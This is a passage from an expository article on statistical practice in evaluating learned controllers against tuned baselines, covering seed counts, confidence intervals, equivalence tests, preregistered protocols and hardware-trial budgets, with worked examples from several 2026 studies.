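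Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, use the formula with 1.96 for most of their learning curves, with ten runs per setting. They treat the training run as the unit, averaging each run's timings and its last 50 returns before comparing settings. They also recomputed two results with five runs and with a bootstrap, and took the close agreement as a sign that the results are robust. The agreement between the normal and bootstrap intervals is weak evidence, though, because both are too narrow when there are few runs. The correct intervals would be about 15% wider at ten runs, which is a modest error, and about 42% wider at five.

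The discrepancy is larger in the flow-control study. On a turbulence task, its controller reduced the objective by 51.4 points more than PPO, which had four seeds. Resampling the seeds gave an interval from 30.5 to 65.7 points. Welch's t-test, which allows the two controllers to have different spreads, gave an interval almost twice as wide, from 17.3 to 85.5 points.

Both exclude zero, and a few seeds are enough here to show which method reduces the objective more, though the size of its lead remains poorly known. The four PPO seeds reduced the objective by between 12.9% and 61.6%, and all eight seeds of the new controller reduced it by about 82%. If the two methods were equivalent, every new run would beat every PPO run by chance only once in 495 comparisons. The eight seeds share one learned model of the flow and one set of training labels, however, so their close agreement does not show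 what would happen if the researchers fitted that model again.

### When a study finds no difference

A wide interval that includes zero does not show that two controllers perform equally. On the three-cylinder task, four seeds of the new method averaged a reduction of 17.10% and three PPO seeds averaged 17.57% (Welch's test, $p = 0.10$). The researchers say seven seeds are too few to establish equal performance. An interval calculated from their figures runs from a PPO lead of about 1.1 percentage points to a lead of about 0.1 for the new method, so the data rule out a large difference but not a small one in PPO's favour.

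Showing that two controllers are equivalent requires a separate test. The researcher decides how much worse one controller may be before it matters, then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. The flow-control study did this on a chaotic equation, with a margin of 7.19, which was 10% of the cost of a learned controller trained with TD3. The new controller's cost was 3.0 units higher, with an interval from −1.1 to 7.1, just inside the margin.

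This interval covers variation between eight starting states, but the comparison uses only one trained TD3 controller, whose training took almost ten million solver steps. The test therefore establishes that the new controller is not much worse than that one policy. It does not establish how the new controller compares with a typical TD3 controller, which could be better or worse than the one tested.

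### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly 95% intervals narrow as seeds are added. They trained eight learning methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of their eight safe-control tasks. Averaged over methods and tasks, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

They describe the benefit beyond five seeds as small on most tasks, and used ten for their main results. This is correct in percentage points, since the half-width falls fastest before five seeds. For normally distributed scores, though, a half-width of 22% at five seeds should fall to about 13% at ten and 8% at 20. A study looking for a 10% improvement needs those extra seeds. Even on the two easiest tasks, where the half-width at ten seeds was about 5%, a 3% improvement like the one in the invented example would be too small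 to distinguish from noise. On the three hardest tasks, the half-width at ten seeds was still around 30%.

Small samples can also look more certain than large ones. On the block-pushing and arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. If one method's scores were normally distributed, this would happen about 3 or 4 times in 100. Occasional failed runs make it far more common. If one run in six fails, three runs include no failure 58% of the time, and the resulting interval doesn't reflect the risk of failure. Tomilin and colleagues report that training sometimes produces no useful policy on the hardest tasks.

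Five or ten seeds also give an unreliable count of failures. Almost a quarter of the runs in Recht's random-search experiment were slow. At that rate, a researcher would see no slow runs about 24% of the time with five runs and about 6% of the time with ten.

### Five seeds, then five more

The clearest example of what a second batch of seeds can do is *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studies a Chinese card game for two teams of two in which a match lasts about twelve rounds. The baseline learner improves by playing against itself, and the label on each action combines the result of the round with that of the match. The new version adds a third term to the label, the change during the round in the predicted probability of winning the match. Both versions are learned, so both depend on the seed.

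Two policies play pairs of matches with the teams swapped, and a policy earns 1 for winning both, 0 for a split and −1 for losing both. In the first five seeds, the new version's leads over the baseline version were +0.145, +0.135, −0.125, +0.155 and −0.140. The mean is +0.034, and the published bootstrap interval runs from −0.080 to 0.147. A t-interval on the same five numbers is much wider, from about −0.16 to 0.22.

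The three positive seeds gave almost identical leads. A study that had run only those three would have reported a highly significant lead of 0.145 ± 0.025. This set is one of the ten ways to pick three of the five seeds.

Zou and colleagues had also used the first five seeds to choose between two strengths of the new term, so these results slightly favour the strength they kept. After fixing the analysis, they trained five more seeds of each version. None of the five gave a positive lead, and the mean lead was −0.056, with a t-interval from −0.083 to −0.030. Pooling all ten seeds gave a mean of −0.030, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.025, which includes zero.

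The pooled figure differs from the average of the two means, which is −0.011, probably because it uses scores from a re-evaluation of the first five seeds. In the re-evaluation, the two versions played each other directly on 500 new pairs. The average lead was −0.006, and seed 4's lead fell from +0.155 to −0.004. The original scores came from only 200 pairs per seed, so some of the first batch's apparent success was evaluation noise.

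Taken alone, the second batch would suggest that the new term is harmful. Its interval is narrow because the five leads had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, compared with 0.15 in the first batch and 0.11 after the re-evaluation. A standard deviation estimated from five seeds is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Even that range does not easily account for the difference between the two batches, which the paper does not explain. The safest conclusion is the pooled one, that the new term brings no reliable benefit and may do some harm.

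One of the trained policies is better than its baseline. Zou and colleagues tested the seed-1 policy against the baseline policy from the same seed on 1,000 fresh pairs. The seed-1 policy led by 0.143, with an interval from 0.103 to 0.183, and won about 57% of matches. This result is as solid as the ten-seed result and doesn't conflict with it. Someone who wants a strong GuanDan player can use the seed-1 policy, but has no reason to expect the extra term to help in a new training run.

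### From five seeds to a hundred

Advice about seeds has become steadily more demanding. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, divided the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that seemed to come from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so this example shows that such a split can happen but not how often. Every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and some reported the average of only the best runs. In the invented example, reporting only the best five of ten training runs would lower the measured cost by about 2.2 units and nearly double the improvement.

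Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recount that experiment and turn the problem into one of statistical testing. They recommend Welch's test, which divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

In their main example, Colas and colleagues compare two algorithms on a simulated running cheetah, with five seeds each. Welch's test gave $p = 0.031$, and a bootstrap interval put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points of return. Both results indicated that the first algorithm was significantly better, but the two actually performed the same. A 5% threshold allows this error once in 20 comparisons between equal methods, and a paper that tests many methods on many tasks makes many comparisons. Colas and colleagues therefore advise dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons.

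Later work turned to results over many tasks. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite Agarwal and colleagues (2021) for summary measures such as the interquartile mean, which reaches significance with fewer runs, but they prefer the ordinary mean because it includes the worst runs. This is a strong reason to use the ordinary mean for a controller. In the invented example, one training run in six is worse than the tuned baseline, and the interquartile mean would discard all of those runs.

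Jordan and colleagues tested how many seeds the usual bootstrap intervals need. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, which gave them a nearly exact ranking. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and counted how often the intervals failed to contain the true value.

The intervals became reliable somewhere between 10 and 100 seeds per algorithm and task, depending on how the study weighted the tasks. One weighting was reliable from ten seeds, but only because its intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues set the minimum at 100 seeds. Even with that many, the average interval was 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Widely cited papers use one, three or five seeds, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals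 would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computing to be feasible, and that researchers should also run controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

### Why one learner against one baseline needs fewer

The figure of 100 is for ranking many learning algorithms over many tasks, which is harder than comparing one learned controller with one analytic baseline on one plant.

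When a learned controller is compared with a fixed classical one, only the learned controller's results vary with the training seed. The baseline's term $s_2^2/n_2$ in Welch's formula is therefore nearly zero, and the variance of the difference is about half what it would be between two learned controllers with equal spreads. Detecting an improvement of one seed standard deviation with a power of 0.8 takes about ten runs against a fixed baseline, but about 17 runs of each controller, or 34 in all, when both are learned.

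Comparing one learned controller with one classical controller also requires no correction for multiple comparisons. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs, and dividing the 5% threshold by 28 raises the requirement to about 34 runs per algorithm, or 270 in total, if every pair differs by one standard deviation. Jordan and colleagues corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and task, so their bootstrap had to estimate the extreme ends of a distribution, which small samples represent badly. A single 95% interval depends less on those extremes.

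Algorithms that perform similarly are also hard to rank. Jordan and colleagues found that the best algorithm was usually easier to identify when there were fewer to compare, unless the top two were close. Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty too. A study of one plant can't reduce uncertainty this way, but it doesn't have to weight and rescale scores from different tasks.

For a rough plan, the number of seeds needed for a power of 0.8 against a fixed baseline is

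$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\Delta}\right)^2 + 2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest improvement worth detecting. In the invented example this gives ten seeds for an improvement of 3 units and 34 for one of 1.5. An improvement of two or three standard deviations needs only about four or five. The weak point is $\sigma_s$, which the researcher usually takes from a handful of pilot runs. If five pilot runs underestimate it by half, the study needs about four times as many seeds as planned.

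The formula applies to the mean. Showing that training is reliable takes more seeds, because failures may be rare. If one run in six fails, 17 seeds give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Showing that fewer than 3% of runs fail takes about 100 runs without a failure. Ten seeds can therefore establish an average improvement of ordinary size over a fixed baseline, but a claim that the next training run will work requires something closer to the standard that Jordan and colleagues set.

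Computing time is often a weaker reason for running only five or ten seeds than it used to be. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained five methods with 50 seeds each on two small simulated tasks. Sun and colleagues train a navigation policy in under ten minutes, so 100 seeds would take less than 17 hours on the same machine. In the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, a PPO run of 500 million steps on the arm task takes 13 minutes, so 100 runs would take less than a day. Computing time is still a real constraint when the plant takes a lot of computation to simulate. In the flow-control study, one PPO run on the three-cylinder task took about 120,000 solver steps, so 100 runs would take about twelve million.

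## Fixing the protocol before the test

Enough seeds, a tuned baseline and fresh test episodes protect a result only if the researcher commits to them before seeing that result. Otherwise, the researcher can usually find a defensible change, such as another metric or a longer episode, that turns a disappointing comparison into a good one. A frozen protocol guards against this by fixing the plants, the budgets, the measure of success and the analysis in a dated plan before the test data exist.

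In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) asked whether a small neural network adds anything to a heavily tuned PID controller. They fixed their protocol before the test and combined most of the remedies from the previous sections.

### A PID controller inside a network

A digital PID controller stores two numbers between steps, the running integral and the last error. This makes it a tiny recurrent network, meaning a network with memory, and a larger network can contain it exactly. The learned controller in this study adds the output of eight recurrent units to the PID command. Five of its 118 parameters belong to the PID part: the three gains, a filter for the derivative and the strength of the anti-windup. Before training, the recurrent units contribute nothing, so the controller behaves exactly like the PID controller it starts from.

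The simulated plants come from three families. The first is a damped linear oscillator, and the second, the Duffing oscillator, adds a cubic restoring force. In the third, the Hammerstein family, the input passes through a saturating curve, so large commands have proportionally less effect. Each family has 64 training, 16 validation and 64 test plants, and no controller receives their parameters. Halfway through each episode, a constant offset appears at the actuator, and only integral action can cancel it. The cost is mostly squared tracking error, with small penalties for effort and abrupt changes.

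Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tuned the PID baseline twice. The equal-budget PID is the best of 312 settings, each scored on 64 episodes, for a total of 20,000 episodes, the same as one training run. The second baseline, which they call the envelope, used 650 to 1,300 times that budget, more than all 180 training runs of a learned method in the same family combined. For the envelope, they sampled a wide range of settings, refined the best ones and added an evolutionary search from ten starting points. Whenever a chosen value lay at the edge of its range, they doubled the range once and searched again.

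They trained the learned controller with 20 seeds from each of two starting points, a generic one with arbitrary PID gains of the right sign and a tuned one with the envelope's gains. They chose the learning rate and the size limit on the network's output using the validation plants, and recorded the choice with a cryptographic fingerprint before any test.

### The endpoint

An endpoint is the measurement that decides whether a study's main claim holds. Here it compares the generic start with the envelope, because the question was whether learning at an ordinary budget can replace expensive tuning. With $\bar J$ for mean cost over test plants, episodes and seeds, the relative cost is

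$$\mathcal R = \frac{\bar J_{\text{learned}}-\bar J_{\text{envelope}}}{\bar J_{\text{envelope}}}.$$

The claim holds in a plant family if the cost is more than 5% lower and the failure rate is less than one percentage point higher. The tests must reject both $\mathcal R \ge -5\%$ and an excess failure rate of one point or more, so a measured improvement of exactly 5% is not enough to pass. The 5% threshold was a judgement about how large an improvement is worthwhile. Failed episodes are included in the average with a large, bounded penalty.

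They froze the protocol on 21 October 2026, before the test plants existed, but recorded it in their own repository rather than with an outside registry. They made four amendments the same day, none of which used test data. One dropped several learned controllers and the ablations (reruns with one component removed) to save computing time.

The intervals come from resampling test plants, episodes within plants, and training seeds. The table gives the relative cost against the envelope, and negative values are better. Each bound in brackets holds with 98.3% confidence, a level set to account for there being three families.

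| Plant family | Generic start (main claim) | Tuned start |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3.70% (−4.82 to −2.49) | −3.51% (−4.51 to −2.49) |
| Duffing | +14.03% (+10.92 to +17.57) | −3.45% (−4.37 to −2.54) |
| Hammerstein | +3.00% (+2.21 to +3.76) | −1.90% (−2.44 to −1.38) |

No controller failed in any episode, and the main claim did not hold in any family. The improvement on the linear plants is real but too small. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues class that result as "not supported" rather than "inconclusive" because even the most favourable bound is below 5%, though only by 0.18 points. Their alternative way of computing the bounds moves them by up to 0.2.

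The choice of baseline made a large difference. On the linear plants, the mean cost was 0.456 for the equal-budget PID, 0.391 for the envelope and 0.376 for the generic-start network. Against the equal-budget PID, the network would have shown a 17% improvement. About four fifths of that is the gap between the equal-budget PID and the envelope, even though the PID and the network had the same number of episodes.

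The results also depended on the metric. The tuned-start network lowered the squared cost in every family but did not lower the mean absolute error in any, and it raised that error by 30% on the Hammerstein plants. On both oscillators, the equal-budget PID had the lowest absolute error. No controller was tuned for absolute error, so this doesn't settle which one is better, but a researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could have reached several different conclusions.

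### How much was further PID tuning?

Training the tuned-start network also adjusts its PID part, so its improvement might come entirely from better PID settings. The protocol included no comparison that could test this. After seeing the test results, Félix-Arredondo and colleagues therefore retrained the PID part alone from the envelope, with the same budget, seeds and training episodes. Before running this experiment, they wrote down how they would interpret the outcome.

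| Plant family | Retrained PID against envelope | Network against retrained PID | Share of the improvement that the PID alone reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.07% (−1.60 to −0.53) | −2.46% (−3.31 to −1.60) | 30% |
| Duffing | −0.75% (−1.10 to −0.40) | −2.73% (−3.54 to −1.95) | 22% |
| Hammerstein | −1.66% (−2.22 to −1.08) | −0.25% (−0.35 to −0.16) | 87% |

For both oscillators, most of the improvement seems to come from the network. On plants just outside their training ranges, the retrained PID was slightly worse than the envelope, while the network was still 2.0% and 2.3% better. On the Hammerstein plants, nearly all of the improvement came from further tuning. This fits a weakness in that family's baseline, for which the ten evolutionary searches disagreed by up to 4.4%, more than the whole improvement.

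The comparison is exploratory because it was designed after the test. On the linear plants, the retrained PID also used the largest learning rate available, so a wider range might have narrowed the network's lead.

### Keeping the test set closed

The split into tuning, selection and test sets should depend on the claim being tested. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues held out whole plants because they wanted to draw conclusions about new plants. For a claim about one machine, holding out episodes from that machine is enough.

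A written promise to leave the test set alone is easy to break by accident. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of sixty groups of trained agents, planned no evaluation until all sixty had finished. But the software scored each group as it completed, so the researchers saw results before they made a correction and reached their verdict. They report that the correction changed only a denominator, but the plan no longer ensured that results couldn't influence their decisions. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on learned models of fluids, the researchers built the restriction into the code for two of their studies. The program loaded the test data only if the frozen evaluation script requested them and the registered plan was unmodified. The researchers had also rehearsed one study's final run on training and validation data, which is an easy way to find bugs before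 the test data are used.

### Seeds from the smallest worthwhile improvement

The smallest worthwhile improvement, $\delta$, is a practical judgement. It should be large enough to justify the engineering time, safety checks and later retraining that replacing the baseline would require.

There are two ways to use it. A study can test whether the improvement exceeds zero, with enough seeds to detect an improvement of $\delta$. The previous section's formula gives that number. Or it can test whether the improvement exceeds $\delta$ itself, as Félix-Arredondo and colleagues did. This is a stronger claim, and the number of seeds then depends on how far the true improvement $\Delta$ lies above the threshold:

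$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\Delta-\delta}\right)^2+2.$$

If the true improvement is exactly $\delta$, no number of seeds will make the study succeed reliably. The widths of the reported intervals suggest that a network would have needed a true improvement of nearly 7% to pass the 5% test four times in five.

Both approaches rely on a pilot estimate of $\sigma_s$. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used 1,000 training runs of one small image classifier to measure the effect of a poor estimate. They drew pilots of five runs per method, planned a study from each for 80% power, and carried it out on fresh runs. Actual power was only 66% at one margin and 60% at a tighter one, because two thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs. Planning from the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the pilot's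 variance raised power to 80% and 78%, but increased the average total number of runs by about half.

### Several comparisons

With three plant families, the correction that Colas and colleagues recommend divides the 5% threshold by three. Holm's procedure, which Félix-Arredondo and colleagues chose, gives the same protection and loses less power. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, all three claims pass, whereas dividing the threshold by three would pass only the first. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, uses a more general version of the idea because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of policies.

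When a controller must meet every requirement, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. A controller that must pass on both control cost and failure rate has fewer ways to succeed by luck than one that can pass on either, so it is enough for the larger of the two p-values to fall below the significance threshold.

### Equal within a margin

A claim that a learned controller "matches" the baseline needs the equivalence test from the previous section, with a margin the protocol fixes in advance. The test uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

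*When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compares settings of robot policies on matched runs, using a margin of three percentage points and three possible verdicts. Two policies are equivalent if the interval for their difference lies inside the margin, and different if it lies wholly outside. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. An interval can also exclude zero and still lie inside the margin. For example, the network's lead over the retrained PID on the Hammerstein plants is real but certainly below 1%. Pagadala, testing on untouched plants, found a linear model equivalent to a network within a margin set beforehand, and elsewhere claimed only "closeness" because no margin had been set.

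Knopov and Shvai show that studies often have too few runs to support a claim of equivalence. In an earlier study, Knopov had trained an image model in two ways, with two runs each, and found scores 0.0056 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalence margin was 0.01, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. With two runs per method, the chance of showing equivalence was about 3% even if the methods were identical. Twelve runs per method would have raised that chance to 80%. If the true difference was the observed 0.0056, reaching 80% would have taken about 42 runs per method.

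Against a fixed baseline, the requirement is again about half as large:

$$n \approx 8.6\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\delta}\right)^2+2,$$

where $\delta$ is now the equivalence margin.

### A plan for the invented example

Suppose the operator would replace the tuned baseline only if the cost fell by at least 1 unit, or 1%. Before the final training runs, the researcher writes down the following:

| Decision | Value |
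|---|---|
| Main claim | The method's mean cost is more than 1 unit below the tuned baseline's |
| Failure limit | At most one percentage point more failed episodes than the baseline |
| Baseline tuning | 500 sets of gains at each control rate, 200 episodes each; the best ten again on 5,000 selection episodes |
| Learner tuning | Ten settings, including the control rate, with three tuning seeds each |
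| Checkpoint | The best of 50 in-loop scores, chosen separately in each run |
| Final training | 26 new seeds |
| Test | 1,000 new episodes per seed, with the baseline on the same episodes |
| Analysis | One cost difference per seed, and a 95% t-interval |

The figure of 26 seeds is calculated from the tuning runs. Ten settings with three seeds each give 20 degrees of freedom for estimating the standard deviation between seeds, if it is similar at every setting. Suppose the estimate is 3. The upper 80% bound is then about 3.5, and the formula gives $7.8\,(3.5/2)^2+2 \approx 26$ for a true improvement of 3. Estimating the improvement from the tuning scores would be a mistake. If the ten settings are equally good, the best three-seed average looks about 2.7 units better than it is, and the formula would give only seven seeds.

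Tuning the baseline takes 250,000 episodes, less than one training run of the size used for the quadrotor policy. The learner needs 56 training runs, 30 for tuning and 26 for the test. Before opening the test set, the researcher rehearses the analysis on selection episodes and includes a null run.

With the example's true values, a typical result is an improvement of 3 ± 1.2 units. The lower end, 1.8, is above the threshold, and the study will succeed about nine times in ten. If the learned controller fails in one episode out of 50 while the baseline never fails, it exceeds the failure limit, whatever its mean cost.

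If the two controllers had the same true cost, the main claim would fail, but the study would still have nearly a 90% chance of showing that they differ by less than 2 units, provided the researcher had written that margin into the plan. Showing that they differ by less than 1 unit would take about 80 seeds. If the study covered three plants and counted a success on any of them, each plant would need roughly a third more seeds.

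### Hardware trials and slow simulators

On a real machine, the number of episodes becomes the main constraint. In the example, detecting a 3-unit improvement by one trained controller takes about 180 paired episodes if the two controllers' costs have a correlation of 0.75. At five minutes per run, including the reset, those pairs take almost 30 hours. Without pairing, the test needs about 700 episodes per controller.

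Success rates need even more trials because each trial yields only a yes or a no. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, measuring one success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real trials, and separating two policies that differ by twenty points takes 57 matched pairs. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives a figure of 600 to 1,500 pairs for a five-point difference. Studies in the field typically run 10 to 20 trials. A continuous cost gives more information per trial, so it is a better endpoint when trials are scarce.

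A calculation before the first trial can show that an experiment has too few trials to reach significance. *Learning Control as Enabling Layer for Embodied Intelligence Research* (2026) compared PID with a learning variant on a swimming soft robot. The researchers alternated the two controllers to cancel slow drift, which is good practice, and ran each five times per water speed. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences, at the 5% level. With five pairs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 0.0625, so no result at a single water speed could have been significant. A sixth pair would have lowered the minimum to 0.031.

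When each trial takes time and effort, researchers will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. With an ordinary 5% test, checking the results at five evenly spaced points raises the false positive rate to about 14%. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one for robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. A protocol that uses a sequential test fixes the stopping rule and the maximum number of trials instead of a single sample size.

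Slow simulators limit the number of training seeds. With a spread of 3 units across seeds, five seeds can reliably confirm only improvements of about 6 units or more over the 1-unit threshold. A researcher with that budget can still fix the plan before the test and report how large an improvement it could detect, or restrict the claim to one released controller and test it on many episodes. Cutting comparisons also saves computation, but when Félix-Arredondo and colleagues did this, they lost the ablations that might have explained their result.

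### Exploratory work

A frozen protocol is useful once the researcher can state the question. Early work is mostly about finding the right question by trying rewards, plotting failures and following surprises, and a fixed plan would get in the way. The harm comes from presenting an exploratory finding as if it had been the hypothesis from the start. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that this produces overconfidence, whether or not the researcher intends it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, which takes almost no effort.

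*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registering a plan is worthwhile even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because researchers can easily try many variants and report the one that worked. Some critics consider registration pointless in such cases, since anyone can rerun the experiment. With cheap simulation, researchers can also turn an exploratory finding into a hypothesis and test it on plants generated after the idea arose. Pagadala did this after a first study showed that longer training made the network predict better but control worse. Pagadala suspected that the missing sensitivity estimate was the cause, wrote this hypothesis into a second frozen protocol and confirmed it on new plants, although the effect almost vanished when the neurons were much noisier.
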